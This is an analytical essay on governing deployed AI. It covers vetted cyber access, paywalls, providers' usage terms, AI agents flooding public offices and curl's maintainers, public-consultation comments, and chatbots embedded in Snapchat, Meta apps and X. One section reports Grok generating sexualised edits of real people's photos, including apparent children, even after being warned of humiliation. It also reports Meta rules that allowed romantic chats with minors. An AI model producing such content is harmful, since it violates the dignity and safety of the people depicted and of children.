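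Defenders without verified access lose AI help with much of their work. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that its generally available models block most cyber work, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading models. A hospital's only computer technician may have no time to apply and may not know that the programme exists.

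Some bad actors will still get access. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the company doesn't expect its checks to prevent all misuse. Employees can misuse their access and thieves can steal approved accounts, so both companies have tightened login rules. Vetted access mainly gives defenders a head start, which shrinks as attackers gain access to cheap open models. Slow application reviews use up part of that head start, and demand has already pushed reviews for Anthropic's middle tier past the two-week target.

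### Price as a safety lever

Some companies have responded to risks by putting a product or feature behind a paywall. Chai ended free access to its companion app in Australia, and X restricted Grok's image editing to subscribers after people used it to undress women and children in photographs. No published study appears to have measured whether such paywalls reduce harm.

Charging for accounts should work best against abuse that needs many accounts and earns little from each. At $20 a month, someone who needs 10,000 accounts would pay $200,000 a month. The fee would do little to deter a scammer who needs one account and takes thousands of dollars from a victim. A payment card also gives the company a name to investigate, though criminals can use stolen cards.

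For harms to the users themselves, the result depends on who pays. Imagine a companion app with a million users, of whom 50,000 use it heavily (all the figures are invented):

950,000 light users × 0.1% = 950 cases of harm

50,000 heavy users × 4% = 2,000 cases

The company introduces a subscription, and 2% of the light users and 60% of the heavy users sign up:

19,000 × 0.1% + 30,000 × 4% = 1,219 cases

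The app has lost 95% of its users, but its cases of harm have fallen by only 59%, so the rate of harm among the remaining users is more than eight times what it was. Overall harm has fallen by 59% only if the people who left don't come to harm on a free rival.

The company would also now get most of its income from heavy users, so it might lose subscribers if it helped them cut down. With a flat monthly fee, the company earns nothing from an extra hour of chat and has to pay for the computing. If it charges by the message or sells virtual gifts for the character, it profits from longer use. A free app funded by advertising has much the same incentive, so charging a flat fee could be an improvement.

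A paywall is a reasonable temporary measure while a company repairs a feature, but a poor substitute for the repair. If the feature produces illegal images, a subscription only makes people pay to produce them. OpenAI does not rely on payment alone to control access in its cyber programme. *Trusted Access for Cyber* states that buying a contract does not by itself guarantee access to the specialised model.

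### The terms of five providers

*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the rules that Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI had in force in November 2025. It sorted them into 15 categories, such as child safety, weapons and fraud. Anthropic had rules in all 15, OpenAI in 13, Google in 10, DeepSeek in 8 and xAI in 7. The comparison favours Anthropic, because it started from Anthropic's terms and took its categories from Anthropic and OpenAI. DeepSeek and xAI had no rules in the category that covers undermining democratic processes, so inventing the 40,000 voters might not break a specific political rule at either company, though general rules on fraud or platform abuse could still apply.

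Many rules were vague, and Google's were scattered across several documents, so it was hard to tell which ones applied to Gemini. Some rules also fit poorly with the companies' own products. For example, OpenAI's terms stated that its services were not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition, and in January 2026 the company launched ChatGPT Health.

The rules cause particular problems for outside researchers. OpenAI required approval for any national security use, but Davidson and colleagues found no direct link for requesting it. Anthropic forbade using its models to infer people's emotions except for medical or safety reasons, which could rule out ordinary studies of mood in social media posts. Bans on deception cause problems for psychologists, who often mislead participants briefly and explain afterwards. Bans on breaking a model's safeguards are a bigger problem, because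 outsiders have to try to break safeguards to test them. Taken literally, such a ban would forbid the Canadian audit and its 420 attacks.

Davidson and colleagues studied the text of the rules, not their enforcement, and they acknowledge that they did not interview affected researchers. The terms may deter few people in practice, but a researcher who depends on a company's tolerance has a reason to avoid embarrassing it. The paper proposes a standard "Research Use" addendum that would permit genuine research under ethical oversight. Companies already have a model in their cyber programmes, which check a person's identity and purpose before relaxing specific safeguards. A similar tier could serve psychologists and auditors, provided the company being audited did not decide alone who qualified.

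### Ways around the rules

Most people never read the terms they accept, and Davidson and colleagues cite research showing that privacy policies have grown longer and harder to read over two decades. A company can still ban people for breaking a rule they haven't read, but the rule can't deter them beforehand. A short notice at the right moment would deter more people, such as a line telling someone who asks for a fiftieth version of a political message that mass campaigning is against the rules.

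Banned users can also open new accounts, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably from Russia, that returned after earlier enforcement and used ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video models. Identity checks make returning harder. OpenAI's developer verification, for example, limits each person to verifying one account or organisation. Checking everyone this way would reduce privacy as much as universal age checks would, so identity checks make more sense for powerful features than for ordinary chat.

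Resellers weaken both bans and vetting, because the company sees a reseller as one steady customer and can't see who buys from it. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid members of their cyber programmes to pass access on without permission. Monitoring can help enforce this, since an account that switches between unrelated projects at all hours probably has more than one user.

Developers who build legitimate products on a model create a similar problem. A start-up that sells a writing tool has agreed to the AI company's usage policy, but its customers may never see it. If one customer runs a fake campaign, the AI company may see only the start-up's account, and closing that account would cut off every other customer. Anthropic requires separate approval for each outside product in its cyber programme, and doesn't yet approve any that let customers prompt the model directly. Ordinary developer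 access can't have that restriction, because many products depend on customers prompting the model. The AI company could instead require developers to attach an anonymous code for each customer to every request, which would let it block the customer running the campaign without affecting the others.

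## Limits on what AI agents can do in bulk

Blocking the customer behind a fake campaign makes sense because that customer has broken a rule, but thousands of people who have broken no rules can also send a public office more requests than it can handle. This becomes more likely as chatbots turn into *AI agents*. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) use the term for systems built on a language model that have some autonomy and can use tools, such as a web browser. Their definition includes ordinary consumer chatbots, since most can search the web.

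A *mass automated action* is an action, such as filing a complaint, that agents carry out so often that the total matters to whoever receives it. One person may have agents file all the complaints, or thousands of people may each have an agent file one. Limits that work in the first case often fail in the second.

### How legitimate requests cause congestion

The usual harm is congestion, as with the drivers on the quiet street. Suppose an office can decide 100 appeals a week. The simplest model in queueing theory, which assumes that appeals arrive at random and vary in difficulty, gives the average time from arrival to decision in weeks:

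average time = 1 ÷ (weekly capacity − weekly arrivals)

| Appeals a week | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|
| 80 | A quarter of a working day |
| 95 | One working day |
| 99 | Five working days |
| 110 | No stable average, because the backlog grows by about ten a week |

A 19% increase in weekly appeals, from 80 to 95, quadruples the wait. If each appeal takes 25% longer to read, the office's capacity falls to 80 a week, and the 80 appeals it used to handle easily now produce a growing backlog. Schmitz and colleagues call a surge in the number of requests *quantitative flooding* and a surge in their complexity *qualitative flooding*. A rate limit does little to reduce qualitative flooding.

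Job applications show why people use agents to act in bulk even when the result is worse for everyone. Suppose 1,000 people each apply for 20 of 100 vacancies, so employers read 20,000 applications. If agents then apply for all 100 vacancies on everyone's behalf, employers read 100,000 applications and still hire 100 people. Anyone who still applies for only 20 has a worse chance of being hired than the rest. An AI company that capped its own users at 20 applications would therefore put them at a disadvantage against users of rival agents, whereas a job site could apply the same cap to everybody.

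### Floods in government offices

Schmitz and colleagues searched 12 countries for government services under strain and found 84 cases in which officials or a reputable outside source attributed a surge to AI. German social courts, for example, largely blame AI-generated claims for a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025. Some letters they received ran to more than 4,000 pages. The dataset can't show how much of any surge AI caused, and some increases began before ChatGPT existed. Schmitz and colleagues describe the strain so far as moderate.

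In 87% of the cases, AI contributed cheap, legally sophisticated text, and people almost always handled the rest themselves. The search found no clear sign of agents navigating government websites on their own. Limits on autonomous browsing would therefore have prevented almost none of these floods. That may change soon. A columnist in Computer Weekly estimates that an agent could handle an appeal against a council tax band for about 12p. Peters points out in *Drowning in AI tide* that a resident can already use AI to scan every planning notice within three miles of home and object to all of them.

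Some of the extra demand is welcome. Public services often have so many forms and rules that people never claim what they are entitled to, and some governments budget on the assumption that they won't. If agents help these people apply, the office handling the claims will be short of staff, but the applicants have done nothing wrong.

### The flood of bug reports at curl

The most detailed record of a flood of submissions comes from curl, a program for transferring data over the internet that runs in phones, cars and games consoles. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that it has perhaps thirty billion installations. A small team checks outsiders' reports of security flaws.

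In 2025 the curl project received a stream of worthless AI-written security reports, many from people hoping for a reward. LWN, a news site about Linux and open-source software, lists what curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, tried in response. A form asked reporters whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banned reporters could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. The project stopped paying rewards on February 1, 2026.

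The junk reports soon disappeared, but the workload grew. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April, reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15% to 16% of them identified real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI. By May the team was receiving more than one report a day. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg argues that the project can't ignore these reports because a flaw found by AI still endangers users. Somebody has to verify each report, and a real vulnerability also needs a patch and a public explanation.

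Better model behaviour doesn't fix this harm. A maintainer can throw away a nonsensical report in a minute, but an accurate one may take days to deal with. As the models improved, the reports became more useful individually but harder to manage in total.

The curl team eventually refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026, except from customers with paid support contracts, as Stenberg (2026) had announced in June in *curl summer of bliss*. In *What the bliss taught us* (Stenberg, 2026), the maintainers describe almost immediate relief. They had expected a surge of reports when they reopened, but Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*, counted only seven in the first week, roughly the normal rate.

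At more than one report a day, the project would have expected about thirty in July. Perhaps the people who would have sent them turned to other projects or stopped looking. That spared the maintainers work, but any flaws those people would have found may still be in the software, and Stenberg did not know whether attackers had benefited. The risk is real, since by October the project had 22 vulnerabilities waiting for a release, including one serious enough for the team to bring the release forward (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*).

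### Limits at the sender's end

The company that runs an agent can limit what the agent does before anything reaches the recipient. The main options differ in which kinds of bulk activity they could stop.

| Limit | What it can stop | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Quota on submissions per account | One user filing 500 complaints | 500 users filing one each |
| Confirmation before sending or paying | Actions the user never intended | Actions the user wants, or approves without reading |
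| Blocked categories of site | Everything the agent might do there | Text that the user pastes in by hand |
| Spending cap | Runaway purchases | Anything free, such as a public comment |
| Cap on agents running in parallel | Sudden bursts from one user | The same total, spread over a week |

Asking users to confirm each action catches mistakes and also discourages bulk use, because the time it takes rises with the number of actions. If checking a message takes ten seconds, someone sending one complaint will hardly notice, but someone sending 500 will spend 83 minutes approving them. A button that approves all 500 at once removes this delay, so the company should require separate approval for each message that goes to a different person or office. This would slow down a jobseeker with good reasons for sending 50 applications, but only by about eight minutes.

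Companies that send reports themselves have more control. In the autumn of 2026, curl enrolled in a free Anthropic service that scans open-source software for flaws. Stenberg describes the first email in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. It reported 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once, or about six weeks' worth at one a day. The maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity. They classed another 36 as ordinary bugs, three as not bugs, and one as completely wrong. Fixing bugs is useful, but Stenberg had to pass the reports to the team over several days to soften the impact, and he was considering whether to stay in the programme if the findings remained so trivial.

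Anthropic handled consent well but sent its findings too quickly. It could have sent the most serious finding first, then a few others each week, and let the project choose the rate. An agent working for an ordinary user can't do this as easily, because neither the user nor the AI company usually knows how many reports an unfamiliar recipient can handle.

### Limits at the receiver's end

The recipient knows its own capacity and sees the total volume from all senders. Many recipients have responded by making submission harder. Ireland's Commissioner for Environmental Information, who hears appeals over refused information requests, stopped accepting them by email. TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026) quotes staff who hoped that a web form with a word limit would make the real argument easier to find. A word limit addresses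 long submissions, which a rate limit would not. One official doubted that the form would help much, since people could paste AI text into it. In Britain, the information regulator kept existing submission channels open and published advice for public bodies on handling AI-generated requests. Some of these requests misquote the law, according to ICO's *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests* (2026).

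Irish appellants also pay a €50 fee. Fees replace some of the effort that AI has removed. In a simple economic model, someone appeals if:

chance of success × value of winning > cost of appealing

Suppose winning an appeal is worth £200. A strong case with a 50% chance is worth £100 on average, and a weak one with a 5% chance is worth £10. If appealing takes an afternoon that people value at £40, only the strong case goes ahead. If appealing costs only 12p, both go ahead. Adding a £15 fee deters the weak case. If the office refunds the fee to winners, someone with a strong case pays £7.50 on average and someone with a weak case pays £14.25, which still deters the weak case. But the fee separates strong cases from weak ones only among people who can afford £15. Schmitz and colleagues note that many jurisdictions forbid fees for welfare applications.

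A receiver that can identify senders can set limits for each one. A web request normally includes a *user-agent string*, which names the software that sent it, but any program can send a false one. A digital signature is harder to fake. Stenberg describes a recent standard, RFC 9421, in which the sender signs chosen parts of a request with a key, so that the receiver can check who sent them and that they weren't changed on the way. The standard is not specific to AI, but an agent's operator could use it to prove which company's agent sent a request. The site could then give agents a separate access point, with a published limit on how much each may submit.

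A signature like this doesn't show how many people the agent is acting for, so the people themselves must be checked. Schmitz and colleagues recommend connecting the most exposed services to digital identity systems, which would let an office automatically enforce a limit per claimant. A less intrusive idea is *proof of personhood*, in which someone shows that they are a distinct human being without necessarily revealing which one. Either approach would stop one person from posing as many, but wouldn't reduce a high volume of requests that came from many real people.

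### Amazon and Perplexity

Companies will willingly let their agents identify themselves only if websites don't block the agents as a result. Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have been in a dispute over this. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's own account. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for its next step. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise such products, and Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant.

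Amazon sued in November 2025 under US and Californian laws against unauthorised computer access. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) recounts that a district court ordered a temporary ban on the assistant in March 2026, finding that users' permission was not enough without Amazon's. The appeals court suspended that order, then overturned it on August 4. It reasoned that the user is the one accessing Amazon, with the assistant's help. In the opinion, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the court stressed that the assistant relies on the user's direction and can't operate wholly independently.

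The appeals court denied Amazon's request to reconsider on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case has gone back to the lower court. Retail Insight Network notes that the appeals court limited its ruling to the facts before it and set no broader rule for AI agents. The court also didn't order Amazon to serve them.

This dispute is mostly about control, since nobody has shown that Comet's shoppers overwhelmed the store. EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* lists Amazon's complaints, which include a worse shopping experience and risks to privacy. One complaint concerns an aggregate effect. Advertisers pay Amazon for views, so it has to filter out views generated by software before charging advertisers. A single unlabelled visit by an agent hardly affects the count, but millions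 would make it unreliable.

Amazon has a fair claim to know when software is visiting its site, as shoppers do to use agents. A rule could require agents to identify themselves and forbid shops to refuse them merely for being agents, while letting shops limit how fast each customer's agent browses and buys. If shops could refuse agents outright, the agents that identified themselves would be the easiest to block.

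### A consultation with 5,000 comments

Suppose a city consults residents about closing a street to cars. Such consultations usually draw 2,000 comments, but this one draws 5,000, each sent by an agent from a different resident's account. At five minutes each, reading them takes 417 hours instead of the usual 167, and the council must decide in a month.

Past scandals are a poor guide here because they involved doubts about who was speaking. *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?* (Black, 2026) relays a press report that the British health department identified 76% of the 118,756 responses to a 2023 consultation on vaping as fraudulent. Of the valid responses, 79.6% supported the plans for disposable vapes. If the department had counted the fraudulent responses and all of them had opposed the plans, support would have appeared to be only 19%. According to Government Technology's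 *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a company called CiviClick generated more than 20,000 comments against a California plan to phase out gas appliances, and the regulator scrapped the plan.

ACUS's *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments*, from a US federal body that advises agencies on procedure, separates three things that people tend to confuse. The 5,000 comments arrive in mass and a computer wrote them, but they are not falsely attributed if each resident meant to send one. Whether anyone did something wrong depends on what happened before the agent pressed send:

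- A nurse on night shifts dictated three objections and asked the agent to write them up. This is ordinary participation.
- A man followed a campaign's link and approved its text. People have long signed petitions and form letters this way.
- A woman told her agent last year to object to every road scheme nearby, and has never heard of this one. She may well oppose it, but the comment expresses no view of the actual plan.
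- An agent commented for someone who had asked it only to summarise local news. This comment is false, even though the person is real.

The council sees 5,000 similar comments and can't tell these cases apart, but the AI companies can, at least partly, because they have the instructions given to the agents. They could deal with the last two cases by making the agent show each comment to the user and wait for approval. The companies wouldn't need to know the total number of comments to apply this rule.

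The companies are badly placed to limit the volume. If three of them sent 2,500, 1,500 and 1,000 comments, none would see the total unless they shared data, and none would know that 2,000 is normal. Even a company that did know should not hold back comments, because it would be deciding which citizens may address their government, probably in favour of those who wrote first.

The council should handle the volume because it knows the total number of comments and its deadline. It could group comments that make the same argument, read each argument properly, check a random sample for anything the grouping missed, and extend the deadline if needed. A U.S. House of Representatives (2026) bill would require guidance for federal agencies on managing electronic comments. Discarding everything that looks AI-written would exclude the nurse. Blocking by internet address, as Japanese authorities did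 in one consultation, could be worse, because agents running on a company's servers may use the same few addresses for thousands of users.

The council does lose information about how much people care. If commenting takes one tap, 5,000 comments are much weaker evidence that many people care a great deal than 2,000 were when it took an evening. Commenters were never a fair sample of residents, so a council that wants to know what the public thinks should run a random survey and use the consultation to find arguments it has missed.

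### Who bears the cost of limits

Limits on AI agents fall hardest on the people who most need agents. Planning Magazine quotes a consultant who credits online commenting with reaching carers, shift workers and people with disabilities, and closing online channels would shut many of them out again. The Irish officials also worried about accessibility, and one suggested encouraging people to use the form while keeping other ways to appeal. Schmitz and colleagues cite evidence that CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to tell humans from software, no longer do so reliably, so a puzzle may now block someone with poor eyesight and let a bot through.

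Small firms also risk being shut out. A website that admits only agents on an approved list will probably start with those from the largest AI companies, and a start-up may never get its agent reviewed. A large shop could admit its own agent and refuse everyone else's. Open technical standards would help if any developer can get a key and sites publish the same limits for all agents. Someone who runs an agent on a downloaded model can still ignore the rules, so receivers need some limits that don't depend on the agent's cooperation.

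Institutions can increase capacity instead of restricting demand. Governments had introduced AI tools in 21 of the 84 cases, for instance to analyse public comments, and had added friction in 14. Friction is faster to introduce, so Schmitz and colleagues urge governments to identify their most exposed services before demand surges. Volunteer projects are less able to prepare. Stenberg has asked companies that rely on curl to buy support contracts, which would pay for more developers. During the July closure, a contract was the only way to get a vulnerability report handled, but no new company bought one.

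## Chatbots placed inside social and messaging apps

People who open a messaging app to talk to friends may find a chatbot there that they never asked for. *Placement* is the choice of where an AI system appears, while availability is whether someone can get the system at all. ChatGPT is available to anyone with a browser, but a chatbot at the top of a chat list also reaches people who would never have looked for one, even if both run on the same model.

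Moving a chatbot into a social app widens its audience to everyone who uses the app, including children who joined to message their classmates. Someone who already checks their messages thirty times a day will see the chatbot each time. If it answers in a group chat or a public thread, other people see its answers too. The company can combine what users tell the chatbot with what it already knows about their friends and interests. The chatbot is also harder to get rid of than a separate app would be, because deleting WhatsApp may mean leaving the family group.

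Placing a chatbot inside a social network can also help with safety. Unlike a new chatbot app, a social network has years of evidence about whether an account belongs to a teenager, and some parents who already supervise their child's account there.

### How many minors these chatbots reach

The best figures on particular chatbots come from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. Pew surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in the autumn of 2025 for *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025). The table compares their answers with those of adults in Pew's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026).

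| Chatbot | Main way people reach it | Teenagers who have used it | Adults who have used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Its own app and website | 59% | 44% |
| Gemini | Its own app, and Google's other products | 23% | 24% |
| Meta AI | Inside Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and WhatsApp, and its own app | 20% | 14% |
| Copilot | Microsoft's software, and its own app | 14% | 17% |
| Character.AI | Its own app and website | 9% | 3% |
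| Grok | Inside X, and its own app | Not asked | 8% |
| Claude | Its own app and website | 3% | 6% |

Meta AI reached more than twice as many teenagers as Character.AI, which they have to seek out, but only a third as many as ChatGPT. Putting a chatbot inside a popular app doesn't guarantee that teenagers will use it. About six in ten of the teenagers used Instagram, so even if all Meta AI users were among them, only about a third of Instagram's teenage users had tried its chatbot.

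Placement may affect who uses a chatbot as well as how many people do. Among teenagers, ChatGPT use rose with family income, from 48% in households earning under $30,000 to 62% in those earning $75,000 or more, while Meta AI use fell slightly, from 23% to 18%. Teenagers from poorer households are also more likely to use Facebook, so they may encounter Meta AI more often. But Character.AI, which isn't built into a social network, was also more popular in poorer households, so placement can't be the whole explanation.

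These figures probably undercount the use of embedded assistants. Faverio and Sidoti did not ask about Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, although 55% of the teenagers used Snapchat. Someone who types a question into Instagram's search bar may also not realise that a chatbot answered it. DIGIT reports that Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, found that many children did not appear to distinguish between different AI tools.

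Ofcom's figures cover younger children but don't separate embedded chatbots from other chatbots. Among British children aged 8 to 17, 56% used AI and 11% had used it as a friend or someone to talk to. Many children this age use apps that could host a chatbot. PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks* gives the share using WhatsApp as 61% and Snapchat as 50%, and Lisbon Council's *Percentage of 8-17-Year-Olds Recalled Use of Services in United Kingdom* gives 44% for Instagram.

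Common Sense Media surveyed 1,211 people aged 9 to 17 in the United States. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that 36% of nine-year-olds and 73% of thirteen-year-olds had used one of these products. Only 11% of the teenagers who used AI enjoyed it "a lot", and the gap between use and enjoyment was wider than for any other screen medium in the survey. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 57% of US teenagers had used chatbots to search for information, 54% for schoolwork and 47% for fun. Many teenagers may therefore think of a chatbot as a tool for homework, in which case most would lose little if it moved out of their list of friends, provided they could still find it.

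### Snapchat's My AI

Snap, the company behind Snapchat, was the first to put a chatbot alongside friends in an app with a large young audience. It offered My AI, built on OpenAI's technology, to paying subscribers in February 2023 and to everyone that April. My AI had a cartoon avatar like a friend's and was pinned at the top of the chat list. At first, users, including teenagers, had to pay for a subscription to remove it.

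In October 2023 the UK's Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, issued a preliminary notice saying that Snap may have failed to properly assess the privacy risks of its chatbot, My AI, particularly for users aged 13 to 17. Snap then produced a more thorough assessment, and the regulator closed the case in May 2024 without ordering Snap to withdraw the chatbot. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission referred a complaint about My AI's risks to young users to the Justice Department, which is not a finding that Snap broke the law. Utah sued Snap that June, partly over advice the state says My AI gave to minors.

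The British case dealt with whether Snap had assessed the risks to users' data, and a company can meet that requirement without unpinning the chatbot. A rule about placement would address issues such as whether a thirteen-year-old can remove the chatbot, and whether it should appear among the child's friends before the child has chosen to add it.

### Meta's AI characters

Meta offers two kinds of chatbot in its apps. Meta AI is a general assistant, while *AI characters* have their own names and personalities, and many are made by users. In August 2025 Reuters published parts of Meta's internal rules for both. The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed those passages after Reuters asked about them.

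The rules were bad norms for model behaviour, so Meta began by changing them. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* describes Meta's promise to update the chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp so that they would avoid sexual conversations with minors. Meta also restricted teenagers to a small set of characters. In *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*, Meta executives Mosseri and Wang (2025) described these characters as focused on topics such as education, sports and hobbies, and announced that parents would be able to block particular characters or switch off one-on-one chats with all of them.

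Before those controls arrived, Meta announced on January 23, 2026 that it would pause teenagers' access to AI characters worldwide until it had built a new version. The pause covers users who gave a teenage birthday and those whom Meta's age prediction identifies as likely teenagers. Meta AI stayed available to them. Oreskovic (2026) points out that adults kept access to the characters, and that the announcement came days before a New Mexico trial over child safety on Meta's platforms. The timing suggests that the trial influenced the decision but doesn't prove it.

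Meta's pause on teenagers' access to its AI characters is easier to enforce than a norm against romance, because it works regardless of how well Meta has trained the characters. But teenagers can still use Meta AI, the assistant in the same app. If a teenager asks it to play a boyfriend, only its training and filters can prevent it from doing so.

Meta has since concentrated on telling parents more. In April 2026 it began letting them see the topics their teenagers discuss with its AI, starting in five countries, according to The American Bazaar (2026). In July it added alerts about conversations on suicide or self-harm (Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta AI adds additional safety measures*). Parents see a week of topics but not the conversations. This protects the teenager's privacy, but a parent who sees that the topic was relationships can't tell whether their daughter asked about a friend's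 break-up or spent the evening in romantic role-play with the chatbot.

The April tools covered the AI features inside Meta's social apps. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* that Meta did not extend them to the separate Meta AI app until October. For about six months, a teenager could apparently hide a topic from a parent by asking the same assistant about it in the Meta AI app. A parental control should apply to the teenager's account wherever the assistant appears.

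### What the August 2026 agreement covers

On August 26, 2026, Meta settled a case that US states had brought over the effects of Instagram and Facebook on young people. Meta (2026) puts the cost at about $18 billion over ten years, while the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) gives a maximum of $17 billion for the states. The terms still needed court approval when the parties announced them.

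Under the agreement, people under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, which they can lift only with a parent's permission. Another default blocks them from the apps between midnight and 6 a.m. They also get a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use. An independent auditor checks Meta's compliance.

Neither Meta nor the attorney general mentions chatbots or AI characters when describing the terms. So the January pause is apparently still Meta's own decision, which it can reverse when its new characters are ready.

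The time limits might not cover Meta AI. Meta exempts direct messaging from the daily limit and the night block so that teenagers can stay in touch with friends and family, but teenagers can also reach Meta AI through a chat window. It is unclear from the published terms whether Meta counts those chats as messaging. If it does, a teenager whose feed closes at midnight could keep talking to the assistant until morning. Under Meta's earlier parental controls, the time limits that parents could set in 2025 included time spent talking to AIs. The auditor could test whether the new limits do too in one night with a teenage account.

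New Mexico had gone to trial separately and won. Its attorney general told Gioino (2026) that the national settlement doesn't go as far as what the state had already secured (*Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*).

### Grok's image editing on X

My AI and Meta AI mostly answer in private. Grok also answers in public on the social network X, where a user can mention it under someone else's post. In late December 2025, people began using this feature to humiliate others. A woman posted a photograph, a stranger replied asking Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok published the altered picture beneath her post.

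The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from December 29, or about 190 a minute, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group examined 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok had posted and scaled up the results, so its estimate for children is based on roughly a hundred images. It did not check the users' requests, and some of the 3 million images may show invented people or people who had consented. The New York Times estimated at least 1.8 million, a lower figure largely because it counted only images of women and covered nine days.

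X restricted the feature in two main steps:

1. On January 9, 2026 it limited image generation and editing through Grok's public replies to paying subscribers. People who didn't pay could still edit photographs in Grok's own app and on its website.
2. On January 14 it announced that the Grok account would no longer edit real people into revealing clothes for anyone, paying or not. It also promised to block such images in places where they are illegal.

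Reuters then had nine reporters privately ask Grok to alter photographs of themselves and one another. In mid-January, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests, often after the reporters had warned it that the person would be humiliated. Later that month, it did so for 29 of 43. Rival chatbots refused the same requests. But Reuters found that Grok's public account was no longer producing such images in large numbers.

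The restrictions therefore seem to have curbed the public replies much more than they changed what the model would produce. Putting the chatbot in public replies had given users the victims' photographs, an audience and many imitators, and removing the feature from those replies took all of these away. Someone who makes the same picture in a private chat has to find the photograph and post the result themselves. That is a real obstacle for someone making a casual joke, but it would hardly hinder a man with a grudge against his former girlfriend. Stopping him requires a model or filter that refuses such requests in every app.

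Age limits on Grok would have done little to protect the people in the pictures. Only 16% of US teenagers use X, according to Faverio and Sidoti, but a classmate can upload a photograph of a girl who has never used X.

### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

Competition authorities worry that a platform will put its own chatbot in front of users and keep others out. Italy's authority opened a case in July 2025 over Meta's decision to build Meta AI into WhatsApp. In October, Meta changed its terms for businesses that use WhatsApp to ban general-purpose chatbots from January 15, 2026. OpenAI, which said that more than 50 million people had used ChatGPT through WhatsApp, had to withdraw it from the app.

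Anyone could still download the ChatGPT app, as Meta pointed out in its defence. Meta also said that chatbots strained a system meant for businesses to answer their customers. The authorities were concerned with placement, because people who mostly use the assistant already in front of them may never try a better rival. In December 2025, Italy ordered Meta to suspend the terms while it investigated. In February 2026, the European Commission announced its preliminary view that Meta had broken competition law and said it intended to impose temporary measures. In March, Meta offered to readmit rivals in Europe for a year, for a fee.

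The survey figures only partly support Meta's critics. ChatGPT leads Meta AI by a wide margin among both teenagers and adults, even though it isn't available in any large messaging app. But a smaller, little-known rival would benefit much more than ChatGPT from being available in WhatsApp.

Opening the chat list to every chatbot also exposes children to more of them. A platform could reasonably require any chatbot it hosts to recognise teenage accounts and respond properly to suicidal users. To keep these requirements from becoming a pretext for excluding rivals, the platform should publish them, apply them to its own assistant and let an outside party judge which chatbots meet them.

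### Where teenagers go when a chatbot disappears

Meta argues, without offering data, that when teenagers can't use one app, "they simply move to another". It has a financial interest in this claim, because the settlement makes about $5.3 billion of its payment depend on TikTok and YouTube adopting similar limits and paying matching sums. The Lisbon Council's British figures show TikTok and Snapchat gaining young users, and Instagram, Facebook and Messenger losing them, four months after new child safety duties came into force. But those duties applied across services, so the shift may only reflect changes in which apps are fashionable.

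For chatbots, much depends on why a teenager was using the embedded one. Someone who tried it because it was there will probably stop, whereas someone attached to a character has a strong reason to look for a replacement. Suppose that a million teenagers use an embedded chatbot (all the figures are invented):

900,000 casual users × 0.05% = 450 cases of harm

100,000 attached users × 1% = 1,000 cases

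The company removes the chatbot, and 5% of the casual users and 60% of the attached ones move to a service that is twice as risky:

45,000 × 0.1% + 60,000 × 2% = 1,245 cases

The company has lost all its teenage users, but total harm has fallen by only 14%. Harm would have fallen by 57% if the other service were no riskier than the original, and would have risen if it were more than about 2.3 times as risky.

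Suppose the company instead moves the chatbot from the chat list to a menu, where teenagers can still find it. If four-fifths of the casual users stop using it and all the attached users continue, 1,090 cases remain, fewer than after removal. Whether removal or relocation is better therefore depends on which chatbots teenagers would use instead. A teenager who moves from a Meta character to ChatGPT gets a teen version with some working protections, while one who moves to a small companion app may get none, as the Australian regulator found.

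Meta does not appear to have published anything on what teenagers did after the January pause. The settlement creates an independent research foundation that will receive data from consenting users. The foundation could ask former users of AI characters which chatbots they use now. It should survey those who chatted most separately, because most of the teenagers in an overall average would be people who had barely noticed the characters.

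Until that evidence is available, removing romantic characters while keeping a plain assistant is a sensible compromise for minors. The assistant should appear among their friends only if they add it, and they should be able to remove it permanently without paying.

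## Staged release, rollback and the withdrawal of features

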